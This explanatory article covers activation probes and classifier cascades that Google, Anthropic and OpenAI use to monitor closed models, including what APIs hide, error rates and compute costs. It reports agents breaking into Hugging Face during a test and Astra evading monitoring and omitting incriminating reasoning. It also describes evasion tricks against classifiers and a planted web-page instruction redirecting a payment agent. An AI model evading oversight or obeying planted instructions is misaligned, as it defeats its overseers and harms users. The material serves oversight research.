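# Who can monitor the internal activations of closed-weight AI agents

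## What an activation monitor reads and what an API withholds

An activation monitor is a program that checks an AI model for misuse or misbehaviour by reading the numbers the model computes internally while it runs. Most monitors instead read the text of the user's request, the model's answer and the commands it issues to other software. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the activation monitors that Google DeepMind now runs in its Gemini models to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks. OpenAI added its own activation monitors with GPT-5.6.

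Running an activation monitor requires access to the model's activations. Anyone with enough hardware can get these from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the strongest models are closed-weight. The developer keeps the parameters private, and everyone else sends requests through an application programming interface (API), which returns only the fields the developer has chosen. Many of these models now work as agents that browse, run code and operate other software over many steps. A company that gives such an agent access to its accounts might reasonably want to run its own monitor. Whether that monitor can read activations depends on what the API returns.

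### From text and pictures to activations

Software called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the language model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In the common design for handling images, software cuts each image into small square patches and a neural network converts them into vectors of the same length as those for text, so a screenshot and the words around it form one sequence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for one of the company's most capable models, lists text and images as inputs and text as the only output.

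The sequence then passes through layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of earlier tokens. In "the invoice came late, so she queried it", the vector for "it" starts out the same as for any other "it". Some layers later, that vector can encode that the word refers to the invoice.

In monitoring, an activation is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. A model with 60 layers that receives 6,000 tokens computes 360,000 activations, each of which can contain thousands of numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The model writes everything this way, including its private reasoning and tool commands, so every token it writes has activations too.

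### The linear probe

The simplest reader of activations is a linear probe, which computes

score = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is an activation and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·x multiplies each number in x by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a single number that shifts this sum up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), maps any number z into the range from 0 to 1. For example, in a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, w = (2, −1), b = −1 and x = (1.5, 0.5) give 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.82. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score is higher the farther x lies along it.

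The weights come from labelled examples. An engineer collects requests, labels the harmful ones 1 and the harmless ones 0, runs them through the language model and saves the activations. The training program starts with arbitrary weights and computes a score p for each example with label y. It measures the error with the cross-entropy loss, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which grows very large when the probe is confident and wrong. Each training step leaves the language model unchanged and moves w by an amount proportional to (y − p)x, towards harmful examples that scored too low and away from harmless ones that scored too high.

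Kramár and colleagues use this method for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They take one activation per token from a layer in the middle of the model and make 1,000 training passes over the whole dataset. The monitor needs one verdict per request, so a basic linear probe averages w·x over all the request's tokens. In a long input, many low values can outweigh a few high ones. Suppose that 50 tokens in a 10,000-token document have a raw value of 6 and the rest have −1. The mean is about −0.97, which gives a score of 0.28, so the monitor doesn't flag the document. A probe that uses the highest value instead gives a score above 0.99. The researchers built several probes on that principle. One of them averages over a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the maximum of those averages, which should make it less sensitive to a single unusual token.

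To act on a monitor's score, a developer has to choose a threshold and a response. In the Gemini set-up, a score above the threshold lets the system start a countermeasure instead of continuing to generate. The response could be a refusal, a second check that uses more compute, or a note to a human reviewer. Setting the threshold means trading missed attacks against false alarms. At a million harmless requests a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means a thousand are wrongly flagged. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold on a separate validation set by minimising a weighted mix of both errors, with the most weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic. Choosing a threshold is hard for cyber requests because an attacker's question can look very much like a defender's.

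Training a probe and running it both require the model's activations. Someone who could get activations for a batch of test prompts, but not for the traffic they want to monitor, could train a probe but couldn't run it on that traffic.

### One request, from the screenshot to the reply

Suppose a firm's accounts department uses an agent built on a closed model. A supplier has emailed an invoice with new bank details. The agent has to compare a screenshot of the invoice with the supplier's web page, update the payee record if the two agree, and report back. An attacker has planted a line of text on the web page, addressed to AI agents, that gives a different account number.

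The firm's software sends the instruction, the screenshot and a description of the available tools. The provider's servers convert these inputs to tokens and compute activations for each token at each layer. An input probe like Gemini's could already produce a score at this point, before the firm receives any response.

The API begins to withhold information at the next step, when the model writes a chain of thought, text in which it works through the problem before acting. According to OpenAI's current guide to reasoning models, customers pay for reasoning tokens but cannot see them. They get a token count and opaque or encrypted items that their software can pass to later calls. An earlier edition, OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, describes an optional summary and includes a sample usage record in which 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the customer could not directly see 86% of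 what the model wrote.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a similar arrangement. According to *Thinking*, its guide to the feature, the API returns either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on recent models. The response also includes a "signature" that holds the full reasoning in encrypted form. "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought," Anthropic writes.

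If the agent uses a search tool that the provider hosts, the provider fetches the web page. If the firm supplies its own browsing tool, the firm's software fetches the page and sends the text to the provider, so the firm has a copy of the planted line and can scan it. In both cases, the provider's server turns the page into tokens and computes the activations, so any change the planted line makes to how the model represents its task happens there.

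The model then issues a tool call, a structured command with a name and arguments, such as an instruction to set the payee's account number. The server sends the call in readable form because the customer's application has to act on it. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the company's guide to that model family, the application executes function calls and custom tools itself. The firm therefore sees the account number before the record changes and can block the change. With Claude, the model pauses mid-response while the application runs the tool. The application then returns the result together with every block of encrypted reasoning, complete and unmodified. The firm can't read this reasoning, even though it concerns the firm's own business, but the server decrypts it so that the model can continue from it.

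The model's layers process the result of the tool call like any other input. The model may then reason further and call more tools before it writes a reply, which the firm receives in full.

An API sometimes also returns the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it chose and to the closest alternatives. These reveal little of the internal computation, but they are useful because they show where the model was close to writing something else. OpenAI does not support them when a GPT-6 model is reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run with reasoning off, so they never return them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can return them when reasoning is off. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra also rejects requests with reasoning off, so it probably never returns them either.

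Activations never leave the server. The response fields that OpenAI and Anthropic describe in these guides do not include them. The closest thing to an internal vector that AI companies commonly sell is an embedding, a single vector that summarises a whole text, but OpenAI marks the embeddings endpoint as unsupported for GPT-6 Astra. It also marks fine-tuning, which would let a customer adjust the model's parameters, as unsupported. Google's rules for its Gemini API may differ.

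Customers could once see more of the reasoning from some models. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, by the programmer Willison, records that OpenAI was already billing for reasoning tokens it did not show when o1 launched in September 2024. But Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, and the switch to summaries came with the Claude 4 models, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which resells access to both companies' models. The stated reasons are brief. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide from the time of its o3 and o4-mini models, cites safety as the reason for showing only summaries, and Anthropic cites preventing misuse. Some recent Claude models may also refuse a request that tries to get them to reveal their reasoning in the reply.

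OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that people who run its open-weight models can use the models' unedited reasoning for analysis and safety research, but warns them against passing it on to end users. OpenAI doesn't share the unedited reasoning of its closed models, but it monitors their full trajectories, including chains of thought, in its internal development and deployment of GPT-6 Astra and similar models.

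### What "access" can mean

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) grades access by how much a person can see of a system and do with it. With black-box access, a person can design inputs, send them and study the outputs, which describes the accounts department above quite well. White-box access, in the paper's strict sense, is unrestricted and includes the weights, the activations, the gradients (which show how a small change to each internal number would alter the output) and the freedom to fine-tune. Grey-box access covers the range between the two. The form closest to white-box is de facto white-box access, where a person can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

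In a looser usage that is more convenient for discussing monitoring, "white-box" means any ability to read a model's internals. The difference matters because a probe needs only one layer's activations, not weights or gradients, and under the strict scheme that is only grey-box access. Token probabilities are also grey-box. GPT-6 Luna provides them when reasoning is switched off, so its customers can already get slightly more than black-box access.

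The grades leave out a distinction that matters more for monitoring. "Access to activations" can refer to three different acts.

Reading means obtaining the activation vectors for some set of inputs. This access is enough to train a probe and test it on your own examples.

Changing activations means writing an altered vector back into the model during a run and letting the run continue. A researcher might add a probe's direction w to the activations and see whether the model's behaviour shifts. This helps distinguish a direction the model uses from one that only correlates with harmful requests. It requires control over the run, so Casper and colleagues place attacks on a model's internal states at the de facto white-box level and above.

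Running a monitor on live traffic means scoring customers' requests as the service processes them, with some power to interrupt them. The mathematics is the same as for reading activations, but live monitoring requires a different kind of permission because it involves customers' privacy and a say in how the service operates.

Each act can occur without the others. An assessor may have access to all of a model's activations in a test environment but never see a real customer's request, and that access does nothing to monitor the accounts department's agent. A customer can also receive a live monitor's verdicts without receiving any activation vectors. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a roughly similar system, which reviews the reasoning and actions of customers' agents on OpenAI's side. The customer receives an error that stops the conversation, or an alert that gives at most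 a category as the reason. OpenAI does not specify there whether the system uses activations.

### Who ordinarily sees what

The table shows what each party normally sees of a closed model. "Not settled" means the OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS documentation above leaves the point open. "Not checked" means the point depends on a contract or a statute, which that documentation does not cover.

| Party | Live requests, replies and tool calls | Full reasoning text | Token probabilities | Activations |
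|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, on its own servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud host | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| API customer | Its own traffic only | No; a summary at most | GPT-6 Astra: no. Some other GPT-6 models: yes, with reasoning off. Claude: not settled | No |
| Independent researcher | Own test queries only | As for a customer | As for a customer | No |
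| Contracted assessor | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | None publicly known in January 2024; later contracts not checked |
| Regulator | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model among those available on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, so some customers use OpenAI's model through Amazon. They gain no extra view of the internals by doing so. For Claude, AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes the same sealed signature field that Anthropic uses. The cloud host's row remains open because a reference page for customers is the wrong place to find out what Amazon itself could read from the machines. That would depend on who operates the servers that hold the weights, and on what Amazon and the model's developer have agreed.

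The entry for assessors is based on a January 2024 finding by Casper and colleagues. As far as was publicly known, outside auditors of leading proprietary systems had worked with black-box access and limited documentation, such as model cards, the short reports that developers publish about a model. Most of the models named here did not exist then.

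## How developers monitor their own deployed models

Almost everything the public knows about activation monitors on closed models comes from the developers, because the activations stay on their servers. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each described at least one system in some detail. The systems are designed to detect different things and use activations from different parts of a conversation, so a good result for one is little evidence that the others work.

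### Google's probes for cyber misuse

Google's probes score a prompt, including any earlier turns of the conversation, before the model begins to answer. Kramár and colleagues did not test whether a probe could flag a response while the model was still writing it, so their results don't show how well a probe would catch an agent that starts from a harmless request and does something harmful many steps later.

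To test how well a probe works on traffic unlike its training data, the researchers used different kinds of prompts for training, validation and testing. For ordinary traffic, they trained on requests from one Google product and tested on requests from another. They set thresholds using prompts unrelated to coding, then tested on coding prompts, which look more like cyberattacks. The training data also included short attacks, synthetic conversations that turn malicious over several turns, and harmless security questions, such as how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

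Some material appeared only in the test, including known jailbreaks (prompting tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, and very long prompts. The long harmless prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code from public repositories. For the long attacks, the researchers placed a harmful request at the start of such a prompt, at the end, or just before the last repository.

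These long prompts were the hardest to monitor. A basic linear probe takes the mean over all tokens, so many harmless tokens can outweigh a few harmful ones. In a 900,000-token prompt, harmless tokens outnumber those in a 100-token harmful request by about 9,000 to one. A probe trained on short prompts does not learn to produce values high enough to compensate. In the test, the mean probe missed 99.13% of long-context attacks, compared with 13.69% of short ones.

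An attention probe replaces the plain mean with a weighted one:

score = Σ exp(q·y) (v·y) / Σ exp(q·y)

Here y is a token's activation after a small neural network has transformed it, and both sums run over all the tokens. The learned vector q determines how much weight a token gets, and v determines how harmful it looks. A probe can have several such pairs, called heads, whose results are added together. The weights help, but harmful tokens are still harder to detect in longer prompts. In a 1,000-token prompt, 100 harmful tokens get half of the total weight if their q·y is about 2.2 higher than that of the rest. In a 900,000-token prompt, it has to be about 9.1 higher. The attention probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks. It flagged none of the long harmless prompts, which contradicts the paper's description of the probe as triggering too often on long prompts.

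The MultiMax probe, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, takes the highest value of v·y for each head and adds these maxima. Harmless text can no longer dilute a harmful passage, but a longer prompt has more tokens that could cause a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. One MultiMax probe with 20 heads caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts, which makes it useless in practice.

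As a compromise, the researchers chose a probe that takes the highest attention-weighted average over a sliding window of ten tokens. The window size doesn't change with prompt length, so dilution is no longer a problem.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% | 2.04% |
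| Selected rolling-window probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.76% | 44.78% | 5.35% |
| Mean linear probe | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% | 6.18% |

In the weighted error in the last column, a false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. Attacks are rare, so a monitor that often interrupts ordinary users would do more damage than these percentages suggest. The weighting is also why a probe that misses nearly every long attack can have an error of only 6.18%.

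The totals are hard to reproduce from the published rates, perhaps because some categories contain several datasets that the totals count separately. Applying the weights once to each of the nine error rates gives about 3.1% for Flash, 4.2% for the selected probe and 12.3% for the mean probe, the same order as in the totals.

Overall, the selected probe came close to the text monitor, Flash, though the error bars are wide and the two failed on different prompts. The probe missed 2.41% of the known jailbreaks, compared with 8.74% for Flash, and raised fewer false alarms on short security questions. It did much worse than Flash on attacks rewritten as stories and on attacks spread over several turns, where it missed 26.25% and Flash missed 13.51%. Another text monitor, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, missed 55.41% of the long attacks.

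Combining the probe with a language model makes sense because they fail in different ways. In a cascade, the system accepts the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash produced a lower error than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty is again large. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also helped, cutting the share of long attacks missed to 1.34%, but it took far more compute.

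A probe's architecture affected its performance more than its random starting point did. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on the validation data. When they resampled those runs, the selected probe beat the mean linear probe every time. They also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. This search independently produced designs resembling MultiMax, and its final probe had an error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from the selected probe's.

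Every method in the comparison missed some of the publicly known jailbreaks, and the researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

The figures come from research probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The production probes that this work informed could differ in architecture, threshold or training data. The paper does not describe what Google does with prompts that the production probes flag.

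### Anthropic's probe and classifier cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that keeps checking while the model answers, to guard against people who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers are named after the "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content, which Anthropic uses to generate their training examples.

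The previous version used one text monitor for the prompt and another for the response, and attackers exploited this separation. Some scattered a harmful question across computer code and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model write in riddles or substitute innocent names, such as calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the response looked harmless to a monitor without access to the prompt. These tricks can make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one such attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. Because the drop varied between attacks, the researchers worried that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

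Anthropic developed an exchange classifier, a single text monitor that reads the prompt and the response together as the model writes. To test it, Anthropic asked people to find one method that would extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would provide. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against Anthropic's earlier system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate.

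That comparison is weaker than it looks. At the old rate, we would expect about four discoveries in 226,000 queries, and two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in five. The two systems also protected different Claude models, although the researchers don't think this affected the result much. Discovery times also suggest that the new system is harder to break. Four attacks got the old system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' own account. Only one attack did so on the new system, and it took 100 hours.

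The exchange classifier took a lot of compute to run, so Anthropic turned it into a cascade. A text monitor that used less compute screened every exchange and sent about 10% to a better monitor. Because a flag from the first monitor led only to another check, Anthropic could set a low threshold for flagging and tolerate many false alarms.

Cunningham and colleagues then made a linear probe the first stage of the cascade. The probe scores the model's activations as each token appears. This creates a training problem that Google's input probes don't have, because the labels apply to whole exchanges, but the first sentence of a harmful answer may be ordinary. A probe that learned to flag such sentences would interrupt many harmless answers.

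The researchers changed the training in two ways to deal with this. They averaged the probe's raw values over a sliding window of M consecutive tokens:

z̄ₜ = (1/M) Σ (w·xₜ₋ₖ + b), for k from 0 to M − 1

The average is high only when the evidence persists across several tokens. The loss function concentrates on the tokens most relevant to the label, so the probe can confidently score the beginning of an exchange as harmless and later classify the exchange as harmful. The vector x can contain activations from several layers joined end to end, whereas Google's probes use activations from one layer.

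In the final system, the probe screens all traffic. When it flags an exchange, the second stage combines the probe's score with that of an external text classifier, and the system refuses if this stage also flags the exchange. The combination did better than either part alone, which suggests that the two pick up different evidence. This may be because a model answering a question about disguised chemicals has to represent the real ones internally, even if its text never names them.

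On Anthropic's production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the original version. The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on it. It measures how often the system would have refused, although the paper's abstract calls it a refusal rate. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so the system would have mistakenly refused at most 0.05% of traffic. The figure does not measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

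The evidence on missed attacks comes from more than 1,700 hours of human testing. No tester found a method that extracted answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is encouraging, but it shows only what those testers could do in that time. Testers in Anthropic's paid programme had also found no such method against the text-only cascade, but experts outside the programme later broke it with automated tools and substantial effort.

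All these results concern weapons of mass destruction, so they don't show how well Anthropic detects cyber misuse, where attackers' and defenders' requests look more alike.

### OpenAI's activation classifiers for misuse

OpenAI calls its probes activation classifiers and uses them while the model writes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model family, the company introduced them on the two more capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, but not on Luna, the smallest. The classifiers cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical risks.

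If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the server pauses the text streaming to the user while a separate check examines the content. The server blocks the response if the check confirms the harm and otherwise resumes streaming. OpenAI uses this mechanism for what it calls "higher risk use cases", a term it does not define when describing the mechanism.

A second mechanism covers all conversations. A fast classifier decides whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity in a way that may need a closer check. On Sol and Terra, OpenAI runs an activation classifier alongside an updated version of its older topic classifier. If either one flags a message, it goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to sort responses into categories of threat and block the worst. In both mechanisms, a flag from an activation classifier prompts another check and does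 not permanently block anything by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for Astra, with classifiers trained separately for each model.

OpenAI measured how much dangerous material the whole system catches on a deliberately difficult test set. The test set contains borderline cases from production traffic, conversations from the company's own investigations and synthetic examples of behaviour the company had not yet seen in use. For GPT-5.6, the system flagged 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. Because the test set is harder than normal traffic, the share of dangerous material the system misses in actual use could be quite different.

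These figures cover the whole chain, so they don't show how much the activation classifiers contribute. OpenAI also doesn't report a false-positive rate alongside them, which matters because a monitor that flagged every message would score 100% on this measure. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. It acknowledges that they can hinder legitimate users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model in ChatGPT or in Codex, its coding agent.

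OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without redesign. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it completed 10.0%, and after further changes, 0%. OpenAI had already found this attack and fixed the safeguards against it, so the final result doesn't predict how often a new attack would succeed.

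### Monitoring OpenAI's own training and testing

The systems described so far mostly protect against misuse by users. Developers also monitor their models for misbehaviour that no user requested, and OpenAI's most extensive disclosed use of activations is for this purpose. This monitoring followed an incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

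OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post published on 18 August 2026, describes a broader monitoring system. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on large reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It had not monitored every training or inference run in which a model could use tools.

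Activation classifiers run on every token the model writes. They pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each more sophisticated and using more compute than the last. The investigators check the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI's classifiers read activations at sampled tokens, which differs from what Google's probes do. If an agent opens a web page containing a planted instruction, the page's tokens are input, and OpenAI's description doesn't say that the classifiers score input tokens. They would have to detect the instruction's effect in the activations for what the agent writes next. This may be enough, because each new token's activations draw on everything before it, but OpenAI gives no detection rates that would show whether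 it is.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour if each step took the full time allowed.

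The coverage depends on the model and on what it is doing:

| Activity | Monitoring required in the August post |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning training with tools, models as capable as Sol or more so | Yes |
| Evaluations with tools, models as capable as Sol or more so | Yes |
| Any other inference with tools, Astra | Yes, after OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities |
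| Any other inference with tools, Sol | Not under this requirement |
| Training or inference without tools | Not under this requirement |

The entries for Sol and for work without tools mean only that the August requirement doesn't cover that activity. OpenAI may still monitor it, since the company already monitored many internal deployments and runs the misuse classifiers on customers' traffic. The August post does not disclose the classifiers' thresholds, their training data or the share of alerts that are false. OpenAI promised a later post with more details.

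### The monitor on customers' agents

OpenAI began monitoring customers' agents for misalignment when it released Astra in September. The monitoring looks for agents acting outside their users' instructions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it covers all external Astra inference that uses tools and "parallels our internal setup". OpenAI doesn't say that the external monitoring reads activations, although the internal system begins with activation classifiers. The review material listed in OpenAI's system card is all text, and OpenAI's announcement two days before the release mentions only "a system of classifiers".

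Whether OpenAI monitors activations matters more for Astra than for earlier models. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. It sometimes evaded monitoring when testers told it to. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking reasoning, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But a monitor that relies on the chain of thought has less evidence if a model learns to leave incriminating information out. Activations might supply that evidence, though OpenAI has published no comparison showing that they do.

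A misalignment monitor is the relevant one for the accounts department whose agent read a planted bank account number on a supplier's web page, because it could detect that the agent was following the page instead of its user. The misuse systems from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI might all let the payment change through, since it is neither a cyberattack in the ordinary sense nor a weapons request.

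The monitor runs alongside the agent, so the agent could change the payee record before the monitor intervenes, as OpenAI acknowledges. The protection also depends on how the firm connects to the model. A ChatGPT or Codex user may be able to review and resume a paused task, but an API customer can't. Some requests to the Responses API, OpenAI's interface for building agents, arrive without a persistent chain of thought or a continuous connection. The system still checks these requests and can raise an alert, but it can't link them into one sequence or pause the conversation. The older Chat Completions API has no misalignment monitoring for Astra, because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time through that API.

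### What outsiders can check

An outsider can roughly measure how often any of these services, as a whole, refuses harmless requests by sending it such requests and counting the refusals. Anthropic calibrated some of its earlier classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and anyone could send the same conversations to a Claude model. But the model may also refuse because of its own training, and an outsider can't tell from the reply whether the model or a classifier was responsible. Similarly, a pause in OpenAI's streaming text might come from an activation classifier or from a busy server.

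Measuring missed attacks is harder because it requires a large supply of harmful requests and a judgement about which answers would help an attacker. Researchers can also lose access, since OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly trigger its monitors. Contracted testers have had more success. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had access to the safety reasoner's chain of thought and to live classifier labels, and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6.

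Outside researchers can check Google's methods more easily than its results. Kramár and colleagues repeated some of their work on open-weight models and public data, so another team can test whether rolling windows outperform means in that setting. Reproducing the 2.64% figure on Gemini would require the model's activations and the test prompts, some of which come from Google's own users. Anthropic's 0.05% figure likewise depends on private traffic from a period that nobody else can sample.

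Readers can't use the published numbers to rank the companies, because each company chose its own measures and test data and decided what counted as harmful. Google reports a weighted error, Anthropic reports a flag rate and a count of successful attacks, and OpenAI reports the share of a difficult test set that its system catches. Outsiders also can't probe OpenAI's internal monitoring through a public service. Only OpenAI knows how many alerts its classifiers have raised, how many were false, and what they missed.

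## What monitoring costs in computing and delay

Anthropic and OpenAI both use a probe to decide which exchanges need a slower check, and Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error from a similar arrangement. Probes are attractive because they take very little computing, but the rest of the monitor can take much more. A server has to extract the activations before its software overwrites them, then run the probe on them. Training a probe, or letting someone outside the company run one, can also mean moving or storing the activations. The slower check needs its own computing, and every alarm takes up a reviewer's or a blocked user's time.

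These five costs differ enormously in size, and most published figures cover only one or two of them.

### Reading activations on the server

Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and each of its activations contains 8,192 numbers. The model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, or about 200 billion operations per token. A linear probe on one layer performs one multiplication and one addition for each of the 8,192 numbers, or about 16,000 operations. The probe therefore adds about one part in 12 million to the model's computation.

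More elaborate probes also need little computation compared with the model. The Gemini probes first pass each activation through a neural network with two layers of width 100. In the invented model, this would raise the probe's work to about 1.7 million operations per token, still less than a hundred-thousandth of the model's. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar calculation for a linear probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. They take the model to have 46 layers of width 4,096, so the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate text monitor built on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion.

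Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe can update its score for each new token with the same amount of computation however long the conversation gets, even though the score is a weighted average over every token so far. The score for each head is a fraction, with Σ exp(q·y)(v·y) on top and Σ exp(q·y) underneath. When a new token arrives, the server adds one term to each sum and divides again, so it only has to store two numbers per head.

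Published comparisons of computing use are consistent with this arithmetic, though the ratios depend on which monitor the researchers compared with their probes. Kramár and colleagues report that a language-model monitor takes over 10,000 times as much computing as their probes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) gives a ratio of about a million. Its probes read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as those about medical treatment. The text monitors that performed about as well had roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters. A 12-billion-parameter monitor needs about 24 billion operations per token, or 1.5 million times as many as the linear probe in the invented example.

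Both ratios leave out the work of extracting activations. The researchers treat activations as requiring no extra computation because the model computes them anyway. But a server normally discards each layer's activations soon after using them, so a monitor has to read or copy them before then.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured the capture step separately on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters. The test used a hook, a small piece of code that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen layer. Capturing the layer's activations added no delay that Gao could distinguish from noise when the model processed one sequence at a time, and it added 0.067% with eight sequences at once. One pass through the model took about 26 milliseconds with a single sequence, and 0.067% of that would be about 17 microseconds. The captured activations took up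 4 to 41 MiB of memory, depending on sequence length.

These results cover only extracting the activations, not running the probe that would read them. They also come from a small model and small batches, whereas a frontier model runs across many chips and handles many users' requests together. The software that schedules this work, such as vLLM, gets some of its speed by fixing the sequence of operations in advance, so a hook that interrupts the sequence could cause a larger slowdown there. Moving data between chips might add delay too. Gao's test is encouraging about extraction in general, but it can't show how much computing and delay extraction would add on a busy commercial service.

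### Moving and storing activations

At 2 bytes per number, copying one layer of the invented model's activations off the server means transferring about 16 kilobytes per token, or 16 gigabytes per million tokens. The text of those tokens takes up about 4 megabytes, so the activations are around 4,000 times larger. Storing the activations from every layer of a 60-layer model would take about a terabyte per million tokens.

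An auditor studying a single long agent session could easily tolerate the transfer time, since sending 16 gigabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two minutes. But a service that processed a trillion tokens a day would produce 16 petabytes of activations a day from one layer. For live traffic at that scale, running the probe on the server takes little computing, while exporting the activations would take a great deal of bandwidth. The server could instead export the probe's scores, which at 2 bytes per token come to 2 megabytes per million tokens.

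Another way to shrink the data would be to export one averaged activation per request, which takes 16 kilobytes however long the request is. But a linear probe gives the same result on an averaged activation as it does by scoring each token and averaging the scores. This is the mean probe that missed nearly all the long-context attacks on Gemini, so averaging would lose the evidence of attacks in long requests, where it saves the most data.

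Developers face the same storage problem when they train probes, and Google and Anthropic have solved it in opposite ways. Kramár and colleagues at Google recommend saving activations to disk. They run Gemini once over the examples, then train the probes on a small set of Google's AI chips and evaluate them on ordinary processors, without keeping a full copy of Gemini running. Their training set had only 3,175 examples. If these averaged 1,000 tokens each, the activations from one layer of the hypothetical model would take up about 52 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

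Cunningham and colleagues recommend recomputing the activations during training. They found that moving activations out of the chips' fast memory took far longer than recomputing them, and that they could test several probes at once on each new batch. Kramár and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of layers. Google's probes read one layer, while Anthropic's read many, which multiplies the storage needed.

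Long prompts make even one layer's activations difficult to store. In the invented model, a 900,000-token prompt would produce about 15 gigabytes of them per layer. When Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe on prompts about this long, the activations did not fit in the chips' memory, and the team had to build software that kept swapping them in and out. Training cost 22 times as much as on short prompts. A developer doesn't have to repeat this training for every request, but the expense is a serious obstacle to trying many probe designs.

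### The second stage

In a cascade, the second stage usually costs much more than the probe. The average cost per request is

cost = probe cost + escalated share × second-stage cost

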